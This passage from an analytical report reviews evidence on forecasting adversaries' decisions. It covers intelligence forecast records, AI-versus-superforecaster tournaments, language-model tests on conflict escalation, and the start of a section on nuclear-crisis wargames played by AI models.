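| Border specialists on borders | 0.097 | 0.128 | +0.24 |
| Other forecasters on borders | 0.092 | 0.128 | +0.28 |

When the nuclear specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters, so they were not simply more alarmist. They may have done better because a weapons programme takes years and leaves technical evidence that specialists know how to read. Border changes often depend on wars and collapsing states, where specialist knowledge may help less.

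However, the study included only 15 nuclear specialists across the two years, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they had biased the test by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The results therefore support only the conclusion that expertise can help with some long-range questions about what governments will do.

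Later tournaments produced far more data. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) describes one in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time, which would not happen if the best scores were mostly luck. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, as did training in probability and working in a team that shared information. The most accurate participants became known as superforecasters.

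### The Canadian intelligence record

Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence agencies do not track how accurate their forecasts are. One exception is the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, whose analysts gave numerical probabilities for forecasts in internal versions of their reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts from 2005 to 2011 in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always stating the base rate, which gives a skill score of about 0.69. The analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's 2005 study.

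The Canadian analysts were also underconfident, unlike Tetlock's experts. They would have been better calibrated if they had changed every 75% to 90% and every 25% to 10%. Adjusting the whole scale in this way cut the typical gap between stated and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes chose and tested the adjustment on the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. They advise other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records.

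The skill score of 0.69 may overstate the analysts' skill, because the base rate depends on how they worded their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes counted both forecasts that something would happen and forecasts that it would not. Suppose 5% of countries on a watch list attack a neighbour each year, and analysts phrase half their forecasts as "will attack" and half as "will not attack". About half of the forecasts will come true, so someone who gives every forecast a 50% chance of coming true gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who gives every country a 5% chance of attacking gets 0.0475, which is a skill score of 0.81, without being able to tell a dangerous country from a safe one. A fairer baseline for the Canadian record would be a forecaster who always predicted the status quo.

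Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, raised a related objection. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were almost certain and right. Experts had rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but only after the events, when the outcomes may have looked more obvious. Tetlock and Mellers also pointed out that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, whereas the poor results in Tetlock's earlier work were clearest for forecasts of five years or more. The best teams in their own tournament, which used similar time frames, had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts.

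*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) tested whether easy questions explained the Canadian analysts' accuracy, using a further set of forecasts that the analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". The forecasts that reports highlighted as key judgements were as accurate as the rest. Near-certain forecasts, which should have been the easiest, separated events from non-events less well than the others did. These results are evidence against the idea that a few trivial forecasts raised the average. They cannot show that the whole set was as hard as predicting a surprise attack, because the study compared the forecasts only with one another.

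### Why intelligence records look better than the conflict tests

Part of the answer is that "no change" is usually a safe forecast over six months. One Canadian example gives a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in that time. In the conflict tests, the disputes had already reached a crisis, and forecasters had to predict which of several decisions the parties would make. Someone could be excellent at recognising that most tensions will not become wars and still be poor at predicting what an opponent will do once a crisis begins.

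The scored forecasts also leave out some of the questions that planners care about most. In the first Canadian study, 15% of the judgements in the reports were conditional, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". Mandel and Barnes did not score these, although they include forecasts of how an adversary would reply to each option, which a planner needs when choosing between them. They also set aside about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous. Including these, with their outcomes treated as partly or wholly uncertain, raised the Brier score only to 0.090, so vague wording doesn't explain the good result. In the later study, though, 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts were too imprecise to score.

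Working conditions may explain some of the rest. Canadian analysts' forecasts went through a manager, and often colleagues and other officials, before reaching readers. The analysts had to defend their forecasts by name, which may explain why they were most cautious on important questions. Tournament forecasters could learn from their scores. Most experts in the conflict tests worked alone from a written description, but working alone may not have made them less accurate, since Green and Armstrong found that collaboration did not help.

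Officials do much worse when they answer quickly and alone. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgements from nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over 40 countries, most of them about present facts. Statements the officials considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They were even more overconfident on questions about the future. The officials did give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their extreme confidence cancelled out the benefit.

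This is compatible with the Canadian record, since a survey answer is a first impression, while several people work on an intelligence report over a longer time. It suggests that a planner's intuition is a poor check on a model's forecast. Reading for two minutes about earlier officials' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, which is still worse than always answering 50%.

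Written reports create another problem because readers have to translate words into probabilities. Mandel and Irwin found that the Canadian forecasts were substantially less accurate when readers interpreted the verbal terms themselves. In a US comparison, five analysts read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. Their estimates scored 0.252, against 0.188 for a prediction market run inside the intelligence community. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) showed that these estimates closely tracked the analysts' own opinions, so the study may have measured those opinions more than the reports. A fair test would give analysts and the market the same questions and collect probabilities directly from both.

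The wording of a question can also distort a human forecast. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a suggested possibility is true than why it is false. Friedman advises spreading the probability over several possibilities at once, as in the forecast of Beijing's four possible moves.

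## What live forecasting tournaments show

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters in two contests on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. However, few of the questions were about what an opponent would decide, and neither contest published separate accuracy figures for those. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of how well these systems forecast in general than of how well they forecast adversaries.

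### How ForecastBench works

The first contest is ForecastBench, which compares new AI systems with a panel of superforecasters from 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines its published code and data. Half of each round's 500 questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates by filling in templates from data series such as share prices, interest rates or ACLED's conflict counts. The other half are "market" questions from the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket and the forecasting platforms run by Metaculus and RAND. For each market question, entrants see the crowd's probability from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus calls this probability the price.

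Entrants answer different questions in different rounds, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, adjusts the scores for difficulty. On its main leaderboard, the adjustment for a market question is simple:

Adjusted score = forecaster's squared error − market's squared error on the due date

Suppose the market gives an event 60%, a forecaster gives it 70%, and it happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.09 and the market's is 0.16, so the adjusted score is −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty statistically.

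The human panel was made up of 39 superforecasters, who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. Karger and colleagues gave them 200 questions drawn at random from a set of 1,000. By August 2026, 57 of the panel's market questions had known answers. On those questions, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173, which is the adjusted score. The overall ranking gives those 57 questions combined as much weight as the panel's 521 resolved dataset questions.

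### How the gap closed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) found that superforecasters were still ahead of every model. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reported a smaller lead and projected that AI would catch up on dataset questions in June, on market questions in August and overall in November. AI caught up in all three cases earlier than projected.

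| Date | Questions and measure | Best AI system | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | All, adjusted Brier score (lower is better) | 0.101 | 0.081 |
| January 2026 | All, adjusted Brier score (lower is better) | 0.102 | 0.085 |
| April 2026 | Market, Brier Index (higher is better) | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| August 2026 | Market, Brier Index (higher is better) | 76.6 | 75.6 |

The superforecaster panel's Brier Index fell 4.7 points between April and August because the index depends on how hard the whole pool of market questions is, and the pool got harder. The panel's forecasts and adjusted score did not change. The harder pool also makes the AI systems' improvement look smaller than it was. On April's scale, the leading system's August result would be about 81.5.

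In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14. None of these results proves that a system is as accurate as the superforecasters, and with a p-value of 0.14, the humans could still have a real lead that the test was too small to confirm.

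The institute cautions that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024, which becomes less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared constantly improving machines with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but its objections are worth taking seriously. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and in earlier tournaments, teams were more accurate than individuals. The institute used the panel's median, which captures some of the benefit of a group,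 but not the benefit of discussion or later news.

The panel and the newest systems also had no questions in common, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Dominus found that forecasters generally improve on the market's forecasts most when its price is least certain, which could have favoured whichever side got more of those questions. Correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' expected score by only 0.0006, so the mix probably did not decide the result.

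Good Judgment also complains about the questions. One market question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Neither requires the judgement about new situations that is supposed to make market questions the harder test.

### The price in the prompt

Entrants can do well on market questions by copying the market price, which is a more serious problem for planners. Dominus tested 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, and 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, needed because a few of 527 entries would appear to beat the market by luck.

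This test is slightly harsher than it sounds, because it compares entrants with the price on the day forecasts were due. The price they had seen was ten days older and somewhat less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077 for the later one. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than they would have by submitting the older price.

The two entries that came closest to beating the market were the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) and Cassi's system (p = 0.004). Dominus argues that these two need no correction for multiple tests because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high score on mostly the same market questions. A more recent test gives a little support to the superforecasters' lead over the market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters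 Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's own forecasters and 0.101 for the market, but it covers only 16 races, one of them still undecided.

Copying the market price matters because a staff asking about an adversary's secret plans will often have no price to give the model. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the price. They scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. These models also had no access to news, so a system with web search should do better. In the final step of Cassi's January entry, a model reviewed any forecast that differed a lot from the market price. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the entry's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap between AI and superforecasters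 at the time. It is unclear how close today's best systems would come to superforecasters if neither saw a price.

Good Judgment points to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had dipped below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but this is weak evidence that the superforecasters have better judgement, because it is only one forecast and Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts, chose it.

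### Claims based on questions already resolved

Some earlier claims of parity came from tests on past questions, which are open to the leakage described above. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and outside research, casts doubt on these claims because nobody has reliably reproduced them in large live tests. In one test on 177 past Metaculus questions, a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952. The model's score was 0.0999 before a statistical correction that the researchers did not apply to the crowd's forecasts, and the result did not hold up on a different set of questions.

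The review rates *AIA Forecaster* more highly. Its system scored 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. The paper reports leaked information in 1.65% of search results. It also describes a live test, but that test had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices, so it could not confirm that the system matches superforecasters.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The outcomes were already known, but according to their developers, the models' training data ended before the questions opened. Lu collected news for 334 questions afterwards and filtered it by date. She collected news for the other 130 on the day each question opened, which rules out leakage through later news. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same Brier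 score on both sets (0.135 and 0.138), so leaked news probably did not help it much.

Lu's study doesn't show that either experts or models forecast better. Lu concluded that experts were far ahead, but wrongly compared the experts' median score across questions (0.0225) with o3's mean (0.1352). A few bad misses raise a mean a lot and barely change a median. The experts' mean was 0.1573, which is worse than o3's, but they answered only 157 of the 334 questions, so the means aren't strictly comparable either. On the smaller set, the experts averaged 0.122 over 41 questions and the best model 0.131 over 130, a difference well within the margin of error.

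The models were fairly well calibrated when they gave an event less than a 10% chance, but overconfident when they rated an event likely. GPT-4.1's forecasts matched outcomes closely up to about 70%, but were much less accurate above that. Qwen3-32B, a smaller Chinese model, gave probabilities near 100% to events that happened half the time.

Lu also asked the models to forecast by writing a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome after the event. o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, and most of the other models did worse too. This is a reason for planners to ask for a forecast separately rather than take probabilities from a scenario that a model has written.

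### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs the other major live contest, which pits a team of ten professional forecasters with strong records against the ten best bots. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts so the bots cannot copy them, which makes this a better test of independent forecasting than ForecastBench's market questions.

| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
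|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These scores are logarithmic. On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the professionals gave the actual outcome a 61% probability when the bots gave it 50%. A score of −1 would mean 50.5% against 50%.

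The spring 2026 contest compared the teams on 99 questions. Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score, so either side could have a modest lead. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did relatively well on numerical questions and worse on yes/no and multiple-choice ones, but the samples were too small to establish a real difference.

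*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the summer contest on 1 December. The remaining difference could easily have been luck (p = 0.935), though professionals still took the four highest individual places. In spring, nine of the ten professionals had beaten every bot.

Open competitions support the same conclusion. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the standings are public. He had changed his mind since the previous year, when he wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

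*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. In the spring contest, none of the simple bots that Metaculus runs with a standard prompt reached the top ten. That prompt tells the model that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible for most questions, but it could make a model slow to recognise a surprise attack.

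### How few questions concern an opponent

Neither contest reports what share of its questions depend on an opponent's choice, but a rough estimate is possible. Nine of Lu's questions, or about 2%, were about relations between China and Taiwan, which is a plausible minimum. Politics and governance made up roughly a quarter of her main set, but that is a generous maximum because many of those questions were about topics such as the US presidential debates. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a Metaculus Cup of about fifty questions, one of which was whether the US would attack Iran. A reasonable guess for a general forecasting platform is therefore 5% to 15%.

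The share in ForecastBench is probably about half that, since half of its questions come from data series. If 5% to 15% of the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions were about an opponent's choice, there would be only three to nine of them. Even if RAND's foreign-policy questions raised the share to a quarter, there would be about 14, which is far too few to tell whether AI matches superforecasters on such questions, however many rounds the AI systems have entered since.

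An overall average can easily hide a weakness on so small a part of the test. Suppose 10% of questions concern an opponent's decision. A model scores 0.25 on these, no better than answering 50% every time, and 0.08 on everything else. Superforecasters score 0.15 on the decisions and 0.09 on the rest. The overall Brier scores are then:

Model: 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.097

Superforecasters: 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.096

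The two would look equal on a leaderboard, even though the model had no skill on the questions an intelligence staff cares about most. These figures are invented, but a gap in this direction is plausible. The institute notes that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, where it helps to look up past figures and work out base rates, and ForecastBench's conflict questions are dataset questions. Market questions are somewhat similar, because about half have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means the crowd already thinks it knows the answer.

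### Accuracy by category

The contests publish little evidence on whether this gap exists. Metaculus lists geopolitics and nuclear risks among the categories in its spring contest but gives no separate scores for them. Lu reports scores by subject but treats politics as a single category. Eleven of the twelve models had better Brier scores on politics than on economics; o3, for example, scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics. Lu gives no base rates, so this may only mean that the political questions were easier. Her calibration results combine all subjects.

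In Lu's study, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave no answer to the nine questions about China and Taiwan. Lu attributes this to censorship in the company's own service. A planner who chose one of these models for its good average score could find that it would not answer questions about a conflict between China and Taiwan.

Human crowds may also have biases that don't show up in an overall average. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowds' forecasts were well calibrated overall but consistently too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. It is unclear from the article whether war was one of them. If it was, a model that relies on market prices would have the same bias.

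Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a February 2026 survey in which many forecasters said that AI does well on questions with plenty of data but struggles with geopolitical judgement, where data is sparse. This is informed opinion, not a measurement, and the same survey gives reason to treat such opinions with caution. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench panel by 2028, but the institute announced likely parity less than five months after the survey.

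More direct evidence of a weakness comes from the conditional forecasts that planners need. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now running tests in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

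## Tests on questions about war and political violence

Some studies test models only on conflict, so the scores are not averaged with results on sport, weather and interest rates, which could obscure a weakness on war. Their results are less favourable to AI than the tournament scores. However, the studies with proper statistical baselines used older or smaller models without live search, and tested predictions of the amount of violence rather than of an opponent's decisions.

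### Why "no change" is hard to beat

Political scientists were using statistics to forecast violence long before language models could. The best-known public system, VIEWS, forecasts monthly deaths from armed conflict for whole countries and for small squares on a map. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) treats VIEWS as the leading benchmark and notes that its map forecasts cover Africa and the Middle East up to 36 months ahead. ACLED runs a similar alert service that forecasts the number of violent events.

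Such systems have to beat some very simple forecasts. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) reports that when VIEWS invited research teams to compete with it, the organisers offered them 123 possible predictors and four country-level benchmarks. One benchmark always forecasts zero deaths, another forecasts roughly last month's number, and the other two use the past 12 or 240 months. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) reports that 99.5% of past monthly values for the map squares were zero, which makes a forecast of zero everywhere hard to beat.

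At the country level, forecasting the same number of deaths as last month was more accurate than forecasting zero in the first three years tested. It was less accurate in 2021–23 because new wars broke out. A forecaster who assumes recent violence will continue will therefore usually do well but will miss the decision to start a war, which planners most want to foresee.

Much of the statistical systems' accuracy also comes from data on past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports AUC scores for VIEWS. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with violence gets a higher risk estimate than one without, so guessing scores 0.5. A bare baseline scored 0.63, adding conflict history raised this to 0.89, and the full system reached 0.95. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) found that its own models, like earlier ones, were better at predicting where deaths would occur than when.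 A high score may therefore mainly show that a system can tell dangerous places from safe ones, and planners already know which places are dangerous.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* examined a set of 40 conflict questions from ForecastBench, of which only five resolved yes. A forecaster who knew nothing about the countries involved would get a Brier score of 0.125 by answering 0% to every question, and 0.109 by answering 12.5%.

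### What models know about violence

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 and Llama-2 could forecast the next month's conflict in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran between 2020 and 2024. The models chose between escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace, and estimated the number of deaths. They forecast first from their training alone, and then with a summary of three months of news, two measures of its tone and weekly death counts.

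The researchers converted the death estimates GPT-4 made without the extra data into the four categories. The accompanying scores show that its estimates for each country fell into the same category every month, so its 83% accuracy in Somalia reflects only how common that category was there. When GPT-4 chose a category directly, it was right about Somalia 17% of the time.

The extra data had mixed effects. GPT-4's average error fell from 176 to 97 deaths a month in Iran but rose from 326 to 363 in Somalia. In Israel it apparently fell from 218 to 94, but all of GPT-4's reported scores for Israel with the data are identical to Llama-2's without it, so one set is probably a copying mistake. The study did not compare either model with a statistical forecast, so it could not show whether either was useful.

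*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) added that comparison. The question was whether deaths in a country over the next 30 days would exceed their recent level by more than 30%. The test covered 660 cases from 22 countries, drawn from the last 40% of the months from January 2020 to February 2026. Deaths rose that much in 132 cases (20%).

| Forecaster | Information supplied | F1 score (higher is better) |
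|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | None | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o | Country and dates | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o | The same plus three months of event counts | 0.168 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Country and dates | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | The same plus three months of event counts | 0.252 |
| Logistic regression | Eleven measures of recent violence, no country name | 0.402 |

F1 combines the share of alarms that were right (precision) with the share of escalations that the forecaster caught (recall):

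F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score gives no credit for correct "no" answers, so someone who always said "no" would be right 80% of the time and score zero. The winning regression, a simple statistical model, showed a little skill. It answered "yes" about 256 times, and about 30% of those answers were right, compared with 20% for "yes" answers given at random.

Given only the country and dates, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language coverage per violent event, including Myanmar and Somalia. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Israel, Iran, Poland and Belarus, so it missed five escalations, including Israel's in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were categorising countries instead of forecasting. But given no information about the past month, a model has little besides the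 country to base a forecast on, and a careful human would also give much the same answer for a country every time.

The fall in F1 scores after the models received event counts is more worrying, because it suggests that they used recent evidence badly. The scores could also have fallen partly because the models answered "yes" less often. Even with the event counts, the comparison with the regression was unequal, because the regression received data on deaths, which the question was about. The study is a good reason to test a model against a simple regression before relying on the model, but it is weak evidence about today's systems, which can search for news.

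### Adding a model to a statistical forecast

A staff that already has a statistical forecast needs to know whether a language model would improve it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show that even a less accurate model can. They combine the existing forecast *g* with the model's forecast *f*:

Combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

Here λ is the weight given to the language model's forecast, much like the weight a person gives to advice. Suppose attacks occur in two of ten months and the statistical forecast is 20% every month, for a Brier score of 0.16. The language model's forecast is 90% in five months that include both attacks and 10% in the other five, for a worse score of 0.25. Moving the statistical forecast 30% of the way towards the model's each month (λ = 0.3) improves the score to about 0.13, because the model's higher forecasts contain information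 that the statistical forecast lacks.

The researchers estimated such weights from questions that had already resolved, then tested them on later ones. Across 4,974 questions, the best of four openly available models scored 0.095 alone, compared with 0.076 for the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. Combining the two lowered the score to 0.073.

Only 72 of the questions came from ACLED. On these, the score improved from 0.155 for an average of standard statistical methods to 0.149 for the combination. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.001 to a gain of 0.012, so the models may have added nothing. The benefit was clearer on 601 questions from INFER, the crowd platform that became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The score on those improved from 0.072 to 0.067. None of the models had web search, so a current system might add more.

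When the models received the existing forecast first, their own forecasts moved closer to it and became more accurate, but the possible gain from combining the two fell by 53%. A planner who wants a second opinion should therefore get the model's forecast before showing it the staff's forecast.

### A war that began after training

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, on what governments would do in the US–Israeli war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. The test used 11 points in time between 27 February 2026, the day before the first US–Israeli strikes, and 6 March. At each point, the models received news that 12 outlets had published up to that moment. The models gave probabilities for 42 questions in total.

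| Theme | Example of a question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | Would gas prices rise significantly? | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of war | Would Iran retaliate militarily? | 0.74 |
| Spread of the war | Would the UK become directly involved? | 0.67 |
| Political signals | Would Iran begin to pursue a ceasefire? | 0.67 |

The score is 1 minus the average gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 50% on every question would score 0.50. The models averaged 0.72 overall. This measure rewards exaggeration because it does not square the gap. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.58, and a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.70. The study has no expert or base-rate forecasts to compare with, so readers can't tell from it whether 0.72 is good. The pattern across themes is more useful, though the economic questions may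 simply have been easier.

The models' reasoning about institutions and material limits was sensible. For example, their answers mentioned that NATO acts by consensus and that no member had been attacked, and Claude's mentioned that insurers could effectively close the Strait of Hormuz by refusing to cover ships. The models did worst at one of the three time points on 3 March, after nine countries had become involved and Israel had sent ground forces into Lebanon. All of them forecast that the war would probably spread further. On the three questions asked at that time point, Claude scored 0.35 and Gemini 0.42, both worse than always answering 50%.

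The models' answers from 27 February, the day before the strikes, are the most relevant to predicting an adversary. The models recognised that the American build-up made strikes likely. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini also gave considerable weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva, and thought Washington might well put sanctions or diplomacy first. Asked how the crisis would end, all five models expected a fairly quick diplomatic settlement. Offers of talks just before an attack have misled human analysts too, and they seem to have misled some of the models here.

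The researchers chose the 11 points in hindsight, partly by asking five people in the region which moments they remembered best. The questions therefore concentrate on moments that proved dramatic, while a staff working in real time would also face many false alarms. Li and colleagues also quote an answer from 28 February that discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which their timeline dates to 3 March. Either the news supplied to the model included later reports or the quotation is misdated.

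### The same evidence under different names

A planner also needs to know whether a model's forecast follows the evidence or the adversary's reputation. Yang (2026) tested this in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* by giving four AI agents identical data with different names attached. The agents had to estimate the chance that an attacker would win decisively against an island in 2028 and say whether that chance was above 50%. In one version China attacked Taiwan, in another State A attacked State B, and in the third Turkey attacked Cyprus.

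Each file held 843 invented records: 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs. Yang built the data so that the true chance was 58%, but reasonable ways of weighing the sources gave answers above and below 50%. Before the experiment, all four agents rated a Turkish victory as more likely than a Chinese one. Each agent then analysed ten versions of the data five times under each set of names, for a total of 600 runs.

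The agents' estimates were generally highest for Turkey and Cyprus, lowest for China and Taiwan, and in between for the anonymous states. The agents also answered "yes" most often about Turkey. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes/no answers, however, did not change with the names. According to Yang, it often applied a fixed rule regardless of the results, so the effect of the names is not inevitable.

The other agents may have been reasoning well, because a real analyst should use background knowledge about China and Taiwan. Suppose the data alone suggest a 58% chance of victory. An agent that gives China a 30% chance before seeing the data should end at about 37%, and one that gives Turkey a 70% chance should end at about 76%. But a planner who also starts at 30% for China and mistakes the agent's 37% for a summary of the data will combine the two and get about 20%, counting the same doubts about China twice.

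Yang found signs that some agents also searched selectively for results that fit their beliefs, though these signs were clearer in a parallel medical experiment than in the geopolitical one. In the medical experiment, GLM-5.2 concluded from the same data in 100% of runs that alcohol caused cancer and in 12% that vaccination did. Clearer instructions about the right analysis narrowed the gap from 88 to 54 percentage points.

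A staff could run a similar check by submitting its evidence twice, once with the names removed, and asking the model to explain any difference between its two forecasts. The check would work less well with real intelligence, since a model could probably recognise Taiwan from the geography alone. The experiment tested forecasts of who would win a war, so it does not show how much a country's reputation for aggression affects forecasts of whether it will start one.

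### Why 73.2% against 68.4% shows so little

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) reports results in which its military planning model, GIPFEL-I, appears to outperform human experts. In a test on 127 major strategic decisions from 1945 to 2020, the model predicted 73.2% of outcomes correctly a year ahead, compared with 68.4% for experts.

But the model was trained on campaign histories running from 1900 to 2026, and on decades of think-tank reports and declassified assessments. A model that has read about the Cuban missile crisis can recall what Khrushchev did instead of predicting it. The paper describes a collection of 2 billion tokens (word fragments) and a training run that processed about 2 trillion, which implies roughly a thousand passes through the same text. That much repetition makes memorisation a particular risk. The 73.2% could reflect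 forecasting skill, memory or any mixture of the two.

The lead is also small, at about six decisions out of 127, and could easily be luck. Imanov and colleagues describe the model's Brier score of 0.176 as well calibrated because it is below 0.25, which is only the score for always answering 50%.

### What counts of violence leave out

Forecasts of deaths and attacks are easier to test fairly, but they capture only part of what an opponent decides. If a government masses troops and its neighbour gives up territory without a fight, the death count is zero, just as it would be if the government had made no threat. A decision in January to invade in May adds no deaths to the data until May. ACLED records some non-violent developments, but not plans that stay secret.

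The same count can also result from opposite decisions. Deaths may rise because the opponent launched an offensive or because it was resisting one, and they may fall because it wants peace or is regrouping for a larger attack. Nemkova notes that ACLED misses more events in countries with less media access, so reported violence can also rise just because more journalists have arrived.

The number of deaths also depends on what both sides do, so planners could not use even a correct forecast of 200 deaths on a border next month to work out whether sending another brigade would raise or lower that number.

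## Predicting and playing the opponent in games and simulated crises

Games avoid some of the problems with conflict data, because researchers can record a forecast before each move, see immediately what the opponent did, and replay the same crisis with one detail changed. But the opponent is a student, a simple program or another language model rather than a government.

Researchers have used language models both to forecast an opponent's moves and to play the opponent in a wargame, an exercise in which players take the roles of decision-makers in a conflict. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, a model might correctly predict that a reckless leader will attack but be unable to act like that leader throughout a crisis.

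### A nuclear crisis with a forecast every turn

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the US and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

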